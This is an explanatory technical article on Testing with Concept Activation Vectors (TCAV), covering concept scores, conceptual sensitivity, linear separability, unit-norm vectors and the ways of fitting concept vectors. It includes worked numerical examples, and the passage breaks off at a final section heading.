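# Linear separability of concepts and unit-norm embeddings in TCAV

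## Concept vectors and the three scores computed from them

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a trained neural network's prediction depends on a concept chosen by an analyst, such as how much an image classifier's output "zebra" depends on stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed it as an alternative to saliency maps, which mark the important pixels in a single picture and leave the viewer to work out what those pixels have in common. The analyst defines the concept by supplying examples of it and gets one number for a whole class of inputs, without retraining the network. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe TCAV as a foundation for much of the later work on explaining networks through concepts.

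TCAV represents a concept as a vector. Researchers use simple geometry to compute at least three different scores from this vector. The scores are easy to confuse because papers and software libraries use overlapping names for them.

### Points, directions and boundaries

A neural network processes an input in successive layers. For each input, a given layer produces a list of numbers of fixed length, called the embedding z (also the activation vector or representation). In an image network, a layer's output is often a grid with several channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one list. The part of the network up to the chosen layer maps an image to z. The part after it maps z to a logit h_k(z) for each class k, which is the raw score before the network turns it into a probability.

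Dive into Deep Learning's *Geometry and Linear Algebraic Operations* introduces two ways to read a list of numbers, as a point or as a direction. Two numbers can give a point on a sheet of paper or an arrow that leads so far right and so far up. The same formulas hold for a thousand numbers, though nobody can picture a thousand-dimensional space. In TCAV, embeddings are points and concept vectors are directions.

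The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (4, 3)·(1, 2) = 4 + 6 = 10. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (4, 3) has length √25 = 5. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, here (0.8, 0.6), which has length one and the same direction as the original. The dot product of two vectors also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative above. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives this cosine, called the cosine similarity. Dividing v·z by only the length of v gives the projection of z on v, which is how far z extends in the direction of v, and is negative if z extends in the opposite direction.

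For a unit vector v and a number b, the points z with v·z = b form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The hyperplane is perpendicular to v, which is called its normal, and it divides the space into a side where v·z is above b and a side where it is below. Two sets of embeddings are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other side.

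The last quantity needed is the gradient of h_k at z, which lists the rate at which the logit changes as each entry of z changes while the others stay fixed. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multivariable Calculus* derives that a small step in any direction changes the logit by approximately the dot product of the step and the gradient. The gradient varies with z unless h_k is a plain weighted sum.

### The TCAV procedure

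The analyst first collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. The concept need not be one of the network's training labels. The sets can be small. When Kim and colleagues tested whether the class "dumbbell" depends on arms, they took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine.

The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups of embeddings. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the entries of z with a threshold, so its boundary is a hyperplane and its weights form a normal vector to it. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the original implementation defaults to a linear support vector machine, with logistic regression as a common alternative. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the normal vector pointing towards the side with the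 concept examples. Dividing the CAV by its length gives v.

Up to this point the class "zebra" has played no part. It enters when the analyst takes images of zebras, computes the embedding z of each, and asks how the zebra logit would change if z moved a little way along v. Kim and colleagues define the answer as a directional derivative, the limit of

(h_k(z + εv) − h_k(z)) / ε

as the step ε shrinks to zero. It equals the gradient of h_k at z multiplied by v. Finally the analyst counts the zebra images for which this number is positive and divides by the number of zebra images.

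Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks on gender. More systematically, *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted a CAV for "dog" and computed the final fraction for all 1,000 classes of the image classifier ResNet50. The fraction was clearly higher for dog breeds than for the other classes, where it was mostly close to one half.

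### What each score measures

The concept score is the projection v·z. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) uses this name for the product of an embedding with a unit concept vector, and treats it as a measure of how close an input is to the concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compute the same product for single tokens, the small pieces into which a transformer divides a text or an image, and call it the concept activation score. The score depends only on the embedding and the concept vector, not on the class or the later layers. It can be any real number, but its magnitude cannot exceed the length of z. The fitted boundary is at a score of b rather than zero, so an embedding with a positive score can still fall on the side without the concept.

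Conceptual sensitivity is the directional derivative, the dot product of the gradient of h_k at z with v. It too is computed for a single input, and it can be any real number whose absolute value is at most the length of the gradient. Unlike the concept score, it depends on the class and on everything the network does after the chosen layer, while z only sets the point at which the gradient is evaluated. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a network encodes a concept, measured by the accuracy of the fitted classifier, from the question of whether the network uses the concept for a prediction, measured by sensitivity. The concept score relates to encoding, so it can be large for an image whose classification would not change if the stripes grew stronger.

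The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs whose conceptual sensitivity is positive. It describes a concept, a class and a layer together, not a single image. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a value near 1 to mean that the concept pushes inputs towards the class, a low value to mean that it pushes them away, and a value near 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect. The score counts only signs, so a positive sensitivity of 0.001 adds as much as one of 50. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that 90% of the zebra inputs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, not that zebras are 90% striped or that stripes supply 90% of the logit. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive. A concept with no effect on any input therefore scores 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit for every input.

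Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of an interpretability library for PyTorch, confusingly uses "TCAV score" for both the product computed on one input and the summary over all inputs. The summary can be either the number of positive sensitivities or the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities.

The 2017 definition uses the gradient of the class's logit, but according to PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the official TCAV code uses the gradient of the class's cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The two versions can give an image opposite signs. Suppose a network gives the zebra and tiger classes equal probability for an image, and a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit at a rate of 1 and the tiger logit at a rate of 3. The published definition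 counts the image as positive for "zebra" because the zebra logit rises, but the official code counts it as negative because the probability of "zebra" falls. TCAV scores from two sources may therefore not be comparable if the sources used different versions.

### Three zebras in two dimensions

Take a layer that produces only two numbers, z₁ and z₂. A classifier fitted between striped and random examples returns the weights (4, 3) and the boundary 4z₁ + 3z₂ = 5. The weights have length 5, so the unit concept vector is v = (0.8, 0.6) and the threshold is b = 1. Let the rest of the network compute the zebra logit as

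h_k(z) = 6z₁ − z₁² + z₂,

whose gradient is (6 − 2z₁, 1). Three zebra photographs have the embeddings below.

| Zebra | Embedding z | Gradient of h_k at z | Concept score v·z | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 | 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8 |
| B | (5, 5) | (−4, 1) | 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0 | −3.2 + 0.6 = −2.6 |
| C | (0, −1) | (6, 1) | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 4.8 + 0.6 = 5.4 |

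Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. To check zebra A's sensitivity by hand, we can move it a distance of 0.1 along v, to (1.08, 2.06). Its logit rises from 7 to about 7.37, close to the increase of 0.38 that the sensitivity predicts.

Ranking the zebras by concept score gives the reverse of ranking them by sensitivity. B has by far the highest concept score, but it is the only one whose logit would fall with more of the concept, because at z₁ = 5 the squared term outweighs the other terms. C has the highest sensitivity, even though it lies on the unstriped side of the boundary. The definitions allow this behavior, but real networks need not show it.

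If the analyst uses the raw weights (4, 3) as the CAV without normalising them, the concept scores become 10, 35 and −3, and the sensitivities become 19, −13 and 27, all five times their previous values. The TCAV score is still 2/3, because multiplying by a positive number does not change any signs. A negative multiplier would reverse the CAV and give 1/3, so the CAV's orientation does matter. Captum stores the classifier's weights as the CAV without dividing by their length. This does not affect the TCAV score, but the sizes of sensitivities to two different concepts are then not comparable, because each is scaled by the arbitrary length of its own weight vector.

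The example logit includes a squared term so that the sensitivity can vary between inputs. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that if only an affine map, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, lies between the layer and the logit, then the sensitivity is the same for every input and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Without the squared term, the example has the gradient (6, 1) everywhere, a sensitivity of 5.4 for all three zebras and a TCAV score of 1. The map is usually affine at the average-pooling layer of networks such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, because that layer's output goes straight into the final weighted sums. A TCAV score of 1 there means only that one dot product is positive, so testing a hundred zebra images provides no more evidence than testing one.

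### Two assumptions

Reading any of these numbers as a fact about stripes requires assuming that the unit vector v separates the concept, meaning that some hyperplane with normal v has the embeddings of striped inputs on one side and those of unstriped inputs on the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, treat the existence of such a hyperplane as a precondition for defining CAVs, and therefore conceptual sensitivity and TCAV scores. The software does not enforce this precondition, and a linear classifier returns weights even if the two sets are not separable. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV, so they add a significance test over repeated runs.

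The other assumption is that every embedding has unit norm (length one), so the concept score is a cosine and stays between −1 and 1. The original method uses a unit CAV to define conceptual sensitivity but places no condition on the length of the embeddings. TCAV can therefore use the zebras above, whose lengths are about 2.2, 7.1 and 1, without rescaling them. The 2017 paper comes closest to normalising embeddings in a visual check, where Kim and colleagues sort images by cosine similarity to a CAV. For instance, sorting pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector brought pinstripes to the top.

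Unit norm matters to people who use the concept score itself as a measurement, and some later models build it in. For example, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) studies classifiers that predict a class only from their concept scores, and uses "spherical scoring" to compare each embedding with a learned concept vector. Someone who normalises embeddings for this purpose and also wants a conceptual sensitivity should still take the gradient at the original z, because the rest of the network receives z.

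## Why TCAV assumes that a unit vector separates a concept

Stated formally, the separability assumption is that there are a unit vector v and a threshold b with

v·z > b for the embedding z of every input that has the concept, and

v·z < b for the embedding z of every input that lacks it.

*Concept Activation Regions* and *Probing the Probes* state the same condition with a bias term added to the product, which equals −b.

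"Every input" can mean every example that the analyst collected, or striped and unstriped inputs in general. The interpretation requires the second meaning, because TCAV applies v to zebra photographs outside both sets of examples. The classifier is trained only on the collected examples, and it may separate those perfectly but misclassify other inputs. *Probing the Probes* fitted logistic regression to 148 concepts in ResNet50, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. A hyperplane separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts, but the average accuracy on new images was 81%.

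The condition also does not determine a unique v. A hyperplane that separates two finite sets without touching either can tilt slightly and still separate them, so separable examples have infinitely many separating unit vectors, and different fitting methods produce different ones.

Separability also gives little information about how much of a concept an input contains. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) compares it with an exact readout, in which a weighted sum of an embedding's entries equals 1 for everything that has a property and 0 for everything that lacks it. An exact readout implies separability, because a threshold of one half divides the two groups, but separability does not imply an exact readout. Suppose a layer produces a single number, which is 3 and 5 for two striped images and 1 for a plain one. A threshold of 2 separates the striped images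 from the plain one, but no multiple of that number equals 1 for both striped images. Nor does separability imply that the image at 5 has more stripes than the image at 3.

### Unit length costs nothing

Suppose the classifier returns weights w and a threshold t, with w·z > t for embeddings z on the concept side. Dividing both sides by ‖w‖, the length of w, gives v·z > b, where v = w/‖w‖ is a unit vector and b = t/‖w‖. Because ‖w‖ is positive, the same embeddings satisfy both inequalities. Requiring a unit normal vector therefore doesn't rule out any separating hyperplane.

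The threshold has to be divided by the same number as the weights, as it is in *Probing the Probes*. In the earlier zebra example, the weights (4, 3) and the threshold 5 became (0.8, 0.6) and 1. Normalising the weights but leaving the threshold at 5 would move the boundary farther from the origin. Zebra A, with a concept score of 2, would then be on the unstriped side instead of the striped side.

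The discarded length contains little information about the concept. If w and t separate the examples, doubling both raises the probability that a logistic regression assigns to each correct label, which lowers the loss. *Probing the Probes* points out that without a penalty on large weights, no finite weights minimize the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. Their final length then depends on when the optimizer stopped. With a penalty, it depends partly on the penalty strength the analyst chose.

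Normalizing each concept vector removes its arbitrary length, which makes sensitivities to different concepts comparable. Each sensitivity is then the change in the logit per unit of distance moved in the layer's activation space. If the zebra logit has a sensitivity of 3.8 to stripes and 1.9 to dots, a short move towards stripes raises it twice as much as an equally short move towards dots.

The TCAV score does not need this scale because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues mention that a metric could consider magnitudes instead, and Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the sign count with a smooth curve, so that large sensitivities count for more than slight ones. Stretching the CAV changes the inputs to that curve. The common scale applies only within a layer, because a distance of 1 may be a large move in one layer and a negligible one in another.

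### A boundary through the origin is a stronger demand

The hyperplane v·z = b lies at a distance |b| from the origin, but the concept score v·z does not include b. This doesn't affect how inputs are ranked, because subtracting the same b from every score leaves their order unchanged. However, reading a positive score as "has the concept" and a negative one as "lacks it" assumes that b = 0. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) makes this assumption when fitting the vector. Its classifier has no threshold, so the vector's dot product with z must be at least zero for every example of one concept and negative for every example of the other.

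Such a vector may not exist even when the examples are separable. Suppose a plain image has the embedding (1, 1) and a striped one has (3, 3). The unit vector (0.71, 0.71) gives them scores of about 1.4 and 4.2, so a threshold of 2.8 separates them. No hyperplane through the origin does, because (3, 3) is three times (1, 1), so their dot products with any vector have the same sign. Embeddings often lie on one side of the origin. For example, the common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so embeddings taken directly after it have no negative entries.

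*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes an extreme case in which all embeddings lie far from the origin, so that the examples of every concept lie in nearly the same direction from it. The paper suggests adding a bias term or analysing a batch normalisation layer, whose output is centred.

Conceptual sensitivity uses v but not the threshold b, because shifting a hyperplane without tilting it leaves its normal unchanged. The fit still needs b, because forcing the boundary through the origin can change v. The threshold also matters when researchers use the projection itself as the measurement. *Beyond Genre* (Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur, 2025) studied music encoders, which have no class logits to differentiate, so it instead computed the fraction of each genre's recordings that lay on the "female vocals" side of a fitted hyperplane. In the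 encoder MERT, the fractions for metal, rock and hip-hop were well below one half. Without the threshold, these fractions would also depend on where the embeddings lie relative to the origin.

### Reasons to expect a flat boundary

Kim and colleagues use one vector space for the state of the network, with coordinates such as neural activations, and another for human concepts. They define an interpretation as a function from the first space to the second and concentrate on linear functions. Each concept then corresponds to a weighted sum of activations, the dot product of the activation vector z with a fixed vector. The points where this sum equals a chosen threshold form a hyperplane. The restriction to linear functions is a choice about the form of an explanation, not evidence about networks. Kim and colleagues allow that the function may be imperfect and will not cover every human concept.

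Some of the evidence came from word vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) recounts the result of Tomas Mikolov and colleagues that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) argued that most semantic information lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units. These findings favour arbitrary directions over single neurons, an idea later called the linear representation hypothesis. They are weaker evidence for separability, because the step from "man" to "woman" can resemble the step from "king" to "queen" without one threshold dividing all female words from all male ones.

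Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured something closer to separability. They trained a linear probe on each of many layers of ResNet-50 to predict the same classes as the network, without changing the network. The probes' validation error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with an almost unbroken decline in between.

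*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how layers can produce this decline. A layer typically applies an affine map and then a nonlinear activation function. Wei and colleagues prove that an affine map that keeps distinct embeddings distinct cannot change whether two sets are separable. Any improvement must therefore come from the activation function, which can also undo earlier separation. An affine map can still prepare the embeddings so that the next activation function separates more of them. Wei and colleagues also certified exact separability of classes in trained vision transformers.

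All of this concerns classes, and the last layer of a classifier gives a reason to expect classes to be linearly separable. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's entries plus a constant, so the points where two classes have equal logits form a hyperplane. The network can tell lions from tigers only if their embeddings fall on opposite sides of that hyperplane. Alain and Bengio note that the training loss directly encourages separability at the last layer, and that separability in earlier layers arises only as a by-product.

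Even for classes, this guarantee is weaker than what TCAV needs, because the last layer separates classes pair by pair, whereas TCAV separates a concept from a mixture of everything else. Suppose the last hidden layer produces one number z, and three classes have the logits −z, 1 and z. The first class has the highest logit when z is below −1, the second when z is between −1 and 1, and the third when z is above 1, so no single threshold on z separates the second class from both of the others.

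Concepts have no labels in training, so the loss does not require the network to separate them. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to believe a network separates concepts unless it was built to do so. *Concept Activation Regions* adds that a concept shared by several classes, such as stripes, can be inseparable even when the classes are separable. Chen and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong for concepts that help distinguish classes, since training may separate these as a by-product, but they are right that training does not guarantee it.

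*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) considers models that must recognise concepts in combinations missing from their training data, such as a striped cup after training on striped shirts and plain cups. It argues that, under certain conditions, the embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the change in the embedding from switching one concept must be perpendicular to the change from switching another.

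Separability follows from these two properties. Let d be the "striped" vector minus the "plain" vector. Switching any other concept moves z at right angles to d, so d·z doesn't change. Therefore d·z takes only two values, one for striped inputs and a smaller one for plain inputs. Any threshold between them separates the two groups. However, an ordinary image classifier need not have these properties.

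The assumption is also practical, because a directional derivative needs a direction and a hyperplane has the same normal everywhere. The normal of a curved boundary changes from point to point, so "towards striped" would mean a different direction for each zebra. *Concept Activation Regions* uses curved boundaries and finds no obvious way to adapt the CAV to them. Besides separability, Walker lists the assumption that a concept's embeddings are homogeneous enough for one vector to capture most of its meaning. Conceptual sensitivity relies on this too, because a step along v should mean "more striped" wherever it starts.

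### Computing a CAV without separability

*Concept Activation Regions* claims that CAVs require a separating hyperplane. This is true if a CAV is defined as the normal of a hyperplane that separates the examples perfectly, but the procedure that people run does not require one, since it returns a vector for almost any data.

A soft-margin support vector machine adds a penalty for each example on the wrong side of the boundary and minimises the total, so it tolerates errors. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has exactly one solution, whether or not the examples are separable. Wenkmann and Garreau prove their main result under an assumption that rules out separability as the number of examples grows. They assume that random embeddings surround the average concept embedding, meaning that a fixed share of them lies beyond that average in every direction.

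This prevents separation because if all concept examples satisfy v·z > b, so does their average. Some random embeddings lie further along v than that average, so they are also above b and on the wrong side. With enough random images, every candidate hyperplane fails in this way. The CAV still converges to a fixed vector as the number of random images grows, and its variance shrinks in inverse proportion to that number, so a CAV can be very stable without separating the concept from the random images. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the surrounding condition generally holds in practice. This is compatible with the 148 perfectly separated concepts above, because with only 50 random images in a space with thousands of dimensions, a separating hyperplane can easily exist.

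*FastCAV* (2025) finds a concept's direction without training a classifier. It uses the unit vector that points from the average of all embeddings to the average of the concept embeddings, and argues that under certain assumptions this vector matches the normal found by a linear support vector machine. The vector can be computed whenever the two averages differ, even if the concept is not linearly separable. Suppose a layer produces one number, which is −3 and 4 for two striped images and 0 for two plain ones. The average is 0.5 for the striped images and 0.25 overall, so the vector points in the positive direction. But no threshold separates the striped images from the plain ones, because 0 lies between −3 and 4, and moving the first striped image's embedding by 3 in the "striped" direction gives the embedding of a plain image.

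The significance test that Kim and colleagues use to filter out meaningless CAVs does not check separability either. They typically train 500 CAVs against different random sets and discard the concept unless the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. This tests only whether the score is consistent. Concept examples that can't be separated from the random ones can still give nearly the same vector, and therefore nearly the same score, every time.

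Separability is therefore needed to interpret the vector, but not to compute it. Because v has length one, moving z a distance ε along v raises the concept score by exactly ε. An embedding with a score s below b crosses the boundary after a distance of b − s, and one already above b stays there. If the concept is separable for all inputs, every real input with a score above b has the concept, so moving along v can reasonably be described as "moving towards striped". If it is not, inputs with and without the concept are mixed above b, and that description is at best true on average. Even with perfect separability, the moved point may not be the embedding of any possible image.

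### The evidence in the 2017 paper

Researchers cannot observe perfect separation on all inputs, so they usually look at the classifier's accuracy. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) says that high accuracy can be read as a sign that the network has encoded the concept. Gebhardt and colleagues treat a CAV with low accuracy as unreliable, but add that the concept may still be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot fully capture.

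Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy layer by layer, on a held-out test set one third the size of the training set. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, but for more abstract concepts such as people and objects it was lower in the early layers and rose in the later ones. They treat the results as approximate lower bounds on where the network learns each concept.

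Because the test images were new, the result is good evidence that a flat boundary roughly separates images of many concepts from other images in at least some layers. It is weaker evidence about what the network learned, because a linear classifier could detect a concept like colour, which is already close to a weighted sum of pixel values, with little help from the network. Alain and Bengio also found that the layers of an untrained network cut a linear classifier's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

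The accuracies also do not show that v represents the intended concept. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that the scores of both probes and CAVs include the contribution of correlated concepts, so a classifier for "people" may partly detect clothes or rooms. Linear boundaries also do not always separate concepts as well as curved ones. In the three networks that *Concept Activation Regions* tested, the advantage of curved boundaries was greatest in the deeper layers.

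The other main experiment tested whether TCAV scores match what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written in each picture. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset with different amounts of noise in the captions. At zero noise the caption always named the class, while at a noise level of 0.3 each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word. A network could therefore learn to classify by the image, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on pictures without captions, where it should remain accurate only if it relied on the image.

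They then fitted one CAV for the image concept, using pictures of the class, and one for the caption concept, using captions with all the other pixels shuffled. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image was high. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image rose as the captions became noisier. When 50 people looked at saliency maps of the same networks, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

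The experiment is good evidence that a CAV can point in a useful direction, because Kim and colleagues separately measured what the networks used, but it is poor evidence for separability. A vector that separates the examples badly can give sensitivities with the same signs as one that separates them well, and therefore the same TCAV score. The concepts were also unusually easy to tell apart. A caption surrounded by shuffled pixels looks nothing like an ordinary photograph, and the image concept for "cucumber" was the class "cucumber" itself, which the network was already trained to distinguish from the other two classes. The experiment did not include a concept like stripes, which several classes share and which has no training label of its own.

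## Fitting the concept vector: classifier, examples and layer

Linear separability of the examples does not determine the direction of the concept vector. It depends on the fitting method, examples and layer the analyst chooses, often by accepting the software's defaults. These choices can change the direction considerably. *FastCAV* fitted linear support vector machines to the same concept images against 30 different draws of 60 random images. In seven image networks, the average cosine between two vectors for the same concept was only 0.22 to 0.45, which corresponds to angles of roughly 63 to 77 degrees. The vectors were still related, since unrelated directions in a space with over a hundred thousand dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. But the classifiers' average accuracies were 81% to 93%, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would not have noticed how much the directions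 differed.

### What each method optimises

Let w be the weights before normalisation and t the threshold. Give each example i a label y_i, which is +1 if it has the concept and −1 if it does not, and define

m_i = y_i (w·z_i − t).

This number is positive when the example is on the correct side of the boundary.

A linear support vector machine minimises

λ‖w‖² + the average of max(0, 1 − m_i),

where the analyst chooses the penalty strength λ. An example with m_i of at least 1 adds nothing to the average. If the examples are separable and λ is small enough, every m_i reaches 1, and all that remains is to make w as short as possible. The nearest example then lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the hyperplane, so the shortest w gives the largest margin. The examples nearest the boundary determine the result, which is how Aslam and colleagues explain why it changes so much with the random images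 drawn.

Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m_i)), often with the same penalty added. Without the penalty, scaling up any w and t that separate the examples brings the loss ever closer to zero, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The weights therefore grow without limit on separable examples, and only their direction is usable.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for classifiers without a threshold, gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin support vector machine, but only logarithmically in the convergence of the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a period in which the weights mostly grow and slowly rotate. An analyst who stops training when the loss is tiny may therefore have a vector whose direction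 would have kept changing with more training.

The third method does not look for a boundary at all. It subtracts the average embedding of the examples without the concept, z̄₋, from the average of those with it, z̄₊, and normalises the result:

v ∝ z̄₊ − z̄₋.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) derive this vector, which they call the Pattern-CAV, by predicting the embedding from the label rather than the label from the embedding, as a classifier does. The Pattern-CAV is the vector h that, together with a constant vector a, minimises the sum of ‖z_i − y_i h − a‖². It equals the covariance of the embedding with the label, divided by the label's variance. With two labels, it points from z̄₋ to z̄₊. The analyst doesn't have to choose a penalty strength or decide when to stop training.

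*FastCAV* instead starts from the average of all the embeddings, but this makes no difference to the direction. With n₊ examples of the concept and n₋ others, Schnoor and colleagues show that

z̄₊ − z̄_all = n₋/(n₊ + n₋) × (z̄₊ − z̄₋).

The two vectors differ only by a positive factor, so they give the same unit vector and the same TCAV score.

Fisher's linear discriminant separates two groups with a linear boundary whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(z̄₊ − z̄₋), where z̄₊ − z̄₋ is the difference between the groups' average embeddings and Σ is the covariance of the embeddings within each group. If embeddings vary equally in every direction, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the difference of averages, so the weights point in the same direction as it does. Otherwise, Σ⁻¹ turns the weights away from the directions with the most variation. *FastCAV* assumes equal variation, among other conditions, when it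 claims equivalence to a support vector machine.

In real networks the methods give similar but not identical vectors. *FastCAV* reports average cosines of 0.81 to 0.90 (angles of about 26 to 36 degrees) between its vectors and those of a support vector machine. Its accuracy was slightly higher in six of seven networks, and it was 46 times faster on average. *ConEx* (2026) uses the difference of averages because it is more robust to perturbations, while *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trains a classifier with the support vector machine's loss.

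### A separator 45 degrees from its concept

An angle of 30 or 40 degrees can reverse the conclusion of a TCAV test. Suppose that plain images have embeddings r(1, 1) and striped images have embeddings (1, 0) + r(1, 1), where r varies between images for reasons unrelated to stripes, such as lighting. Adding stripes to an image moves its embedding by (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the concept's own direction.

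The vector (1, 0) separates striped images from plain ones poorly. Its dot product is r with a plain image and 1 + r with a striped one, so a plain image with r = 2 scores higher than a striped image with r = 0. The vector (1, −1) does much better because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero. This cancels r, so every striped image scores 1 and every plain image scores 0. The best separator is therefore proportional to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from (1, 0).

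Suppose the zebra logit has the gradient (0.2, 0.9) at every zebra image. The sensitivity is 0.2 along (1, 0) but about −0.5 along the unit vector (0.71, −0.71). The TCAV score is 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second, so one analyst would report that stripes always raise the zebra logit and another that they never do.

The first analyst is right about what happens when an image gains stripes. A step of (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so it adds two units of stripes and removes one unit of the lighting variation. The stripes raise the logit by 0.4 and the change in lighting lowers it by 1.1, so the negative sensitivity comes entirely from the lighting.

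*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) describes the general problem. When data contain a signal and a structured distractor, the best weights for recovering the signal are perpendicular to the distractor, so the distractor largely determines their direction. The effect is weaker if the embeddings also vary in other ways. Pahde and colleagues add noise of variance σ² in every direction and let the distractor shift each embedding by a random distance with a variance of 1. For r this means a variance of 0.5, because (1, 1) has length √2. They then find the weights (1, w₂) that minimise the variance of the score, because lower variance at the same average gives logistic regression a higher expected likelihood. For a distractor along (1, 1), the answer is

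w₂ = −0.5/(σ² + 0.5).

This is −1 without the extra noise, which gives the 45 degrees above. With σ² = 1 it is −1/3, and the weights are only 18 degrees from the concept.

The difference of averages recovers (1, 0), but only if r has the same average in both sets. If r were 0.5 lower on average in the striped images, the difference would be (0.5, −0.5), which points the same way as the separator. For classifier-based vectors, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends usually taking all the examples from one class to keep other concepts out of the vector. The same advice makes sense for vectors computed from averages.

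The scale of each embedding entry also affects the concept vector. Pahde and colleagues show that multiplying one entry of every embedding by 1,000 shrinks the weight that an unpenalised logistic regression gives that entry by the same factor, even though the concept now changes the entry 1,000 times as much. The difference of averages grows with the entry, as it should. They note that people usually compute CAVs without rescaling the entries first.

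### Testing the direction in real networks

To measure how often this happens outside toy examples, Pahde and colleagues needed the true direction of a concept, so they created pairs of images that differed only in the concept and subtracted one embedding from the other. The concepts were timestamps added to photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the Pattern-CAV had a higher average cosine with these differences than the support vector machine's vector. However, the support vector machine's vector was better at ranking images with the concept above images without it.

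This is the trade-off in the 45-degree example. The comparison somewhat favours the Pattern-CAV by construction, because an average of such differences is itself a difference of averages. Still, conceptual sensitivity is supposed to follow the change in the embedding when the concept is added.

A second test used ten classes of artificial birds. One part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defined each class, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. This distance ignores the sign of the effect, so a score of 0 would count as much as a score of 1. With the Pattern-CAV, the distance was the largest possible in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier-based vectors fell short. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. Most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new images,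 so high held-out accuracy does not guarantee a useful direction for TCAV.

The strongest evidence comes from attempts to repair networks. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that used timestamps as a shortcut for diagnosing melanoma, and then fine-tuned them with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp vector. If the vector points in the wrong direction, this penalty leaves much of the shortcut in place. They measured accuracy after adding a timestamp to every test image:

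| Vector used for the repair | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 51% | 67% |
| Support vector machine | 36% | 68% | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 37% | 69% | 72% |
| Pattern-CAV | 69% | 71% | 73% |

The Pattern-CAV was far better in VGG16 but only slightly better than logistic regression in the other two models. It also made little difference for a real artefact, band-aids in the photographs, where VGG16 reached 79% with the Pattern-CAV and 78% with a support vector machine.

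Pahde and colleagues suggest that a classifier's vector may be better than the Pattern-CAV for detecting whether an image contains a concept. In the example above, (1, −1) gives a perfect concept score but a misleading sensitivity, while (1, 0) gives an accurate sensitivity but an imperfect concept score. Someone who needs both the concept score and the sensitivity may therefore need two vectors.

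### How the vector varies with the examples

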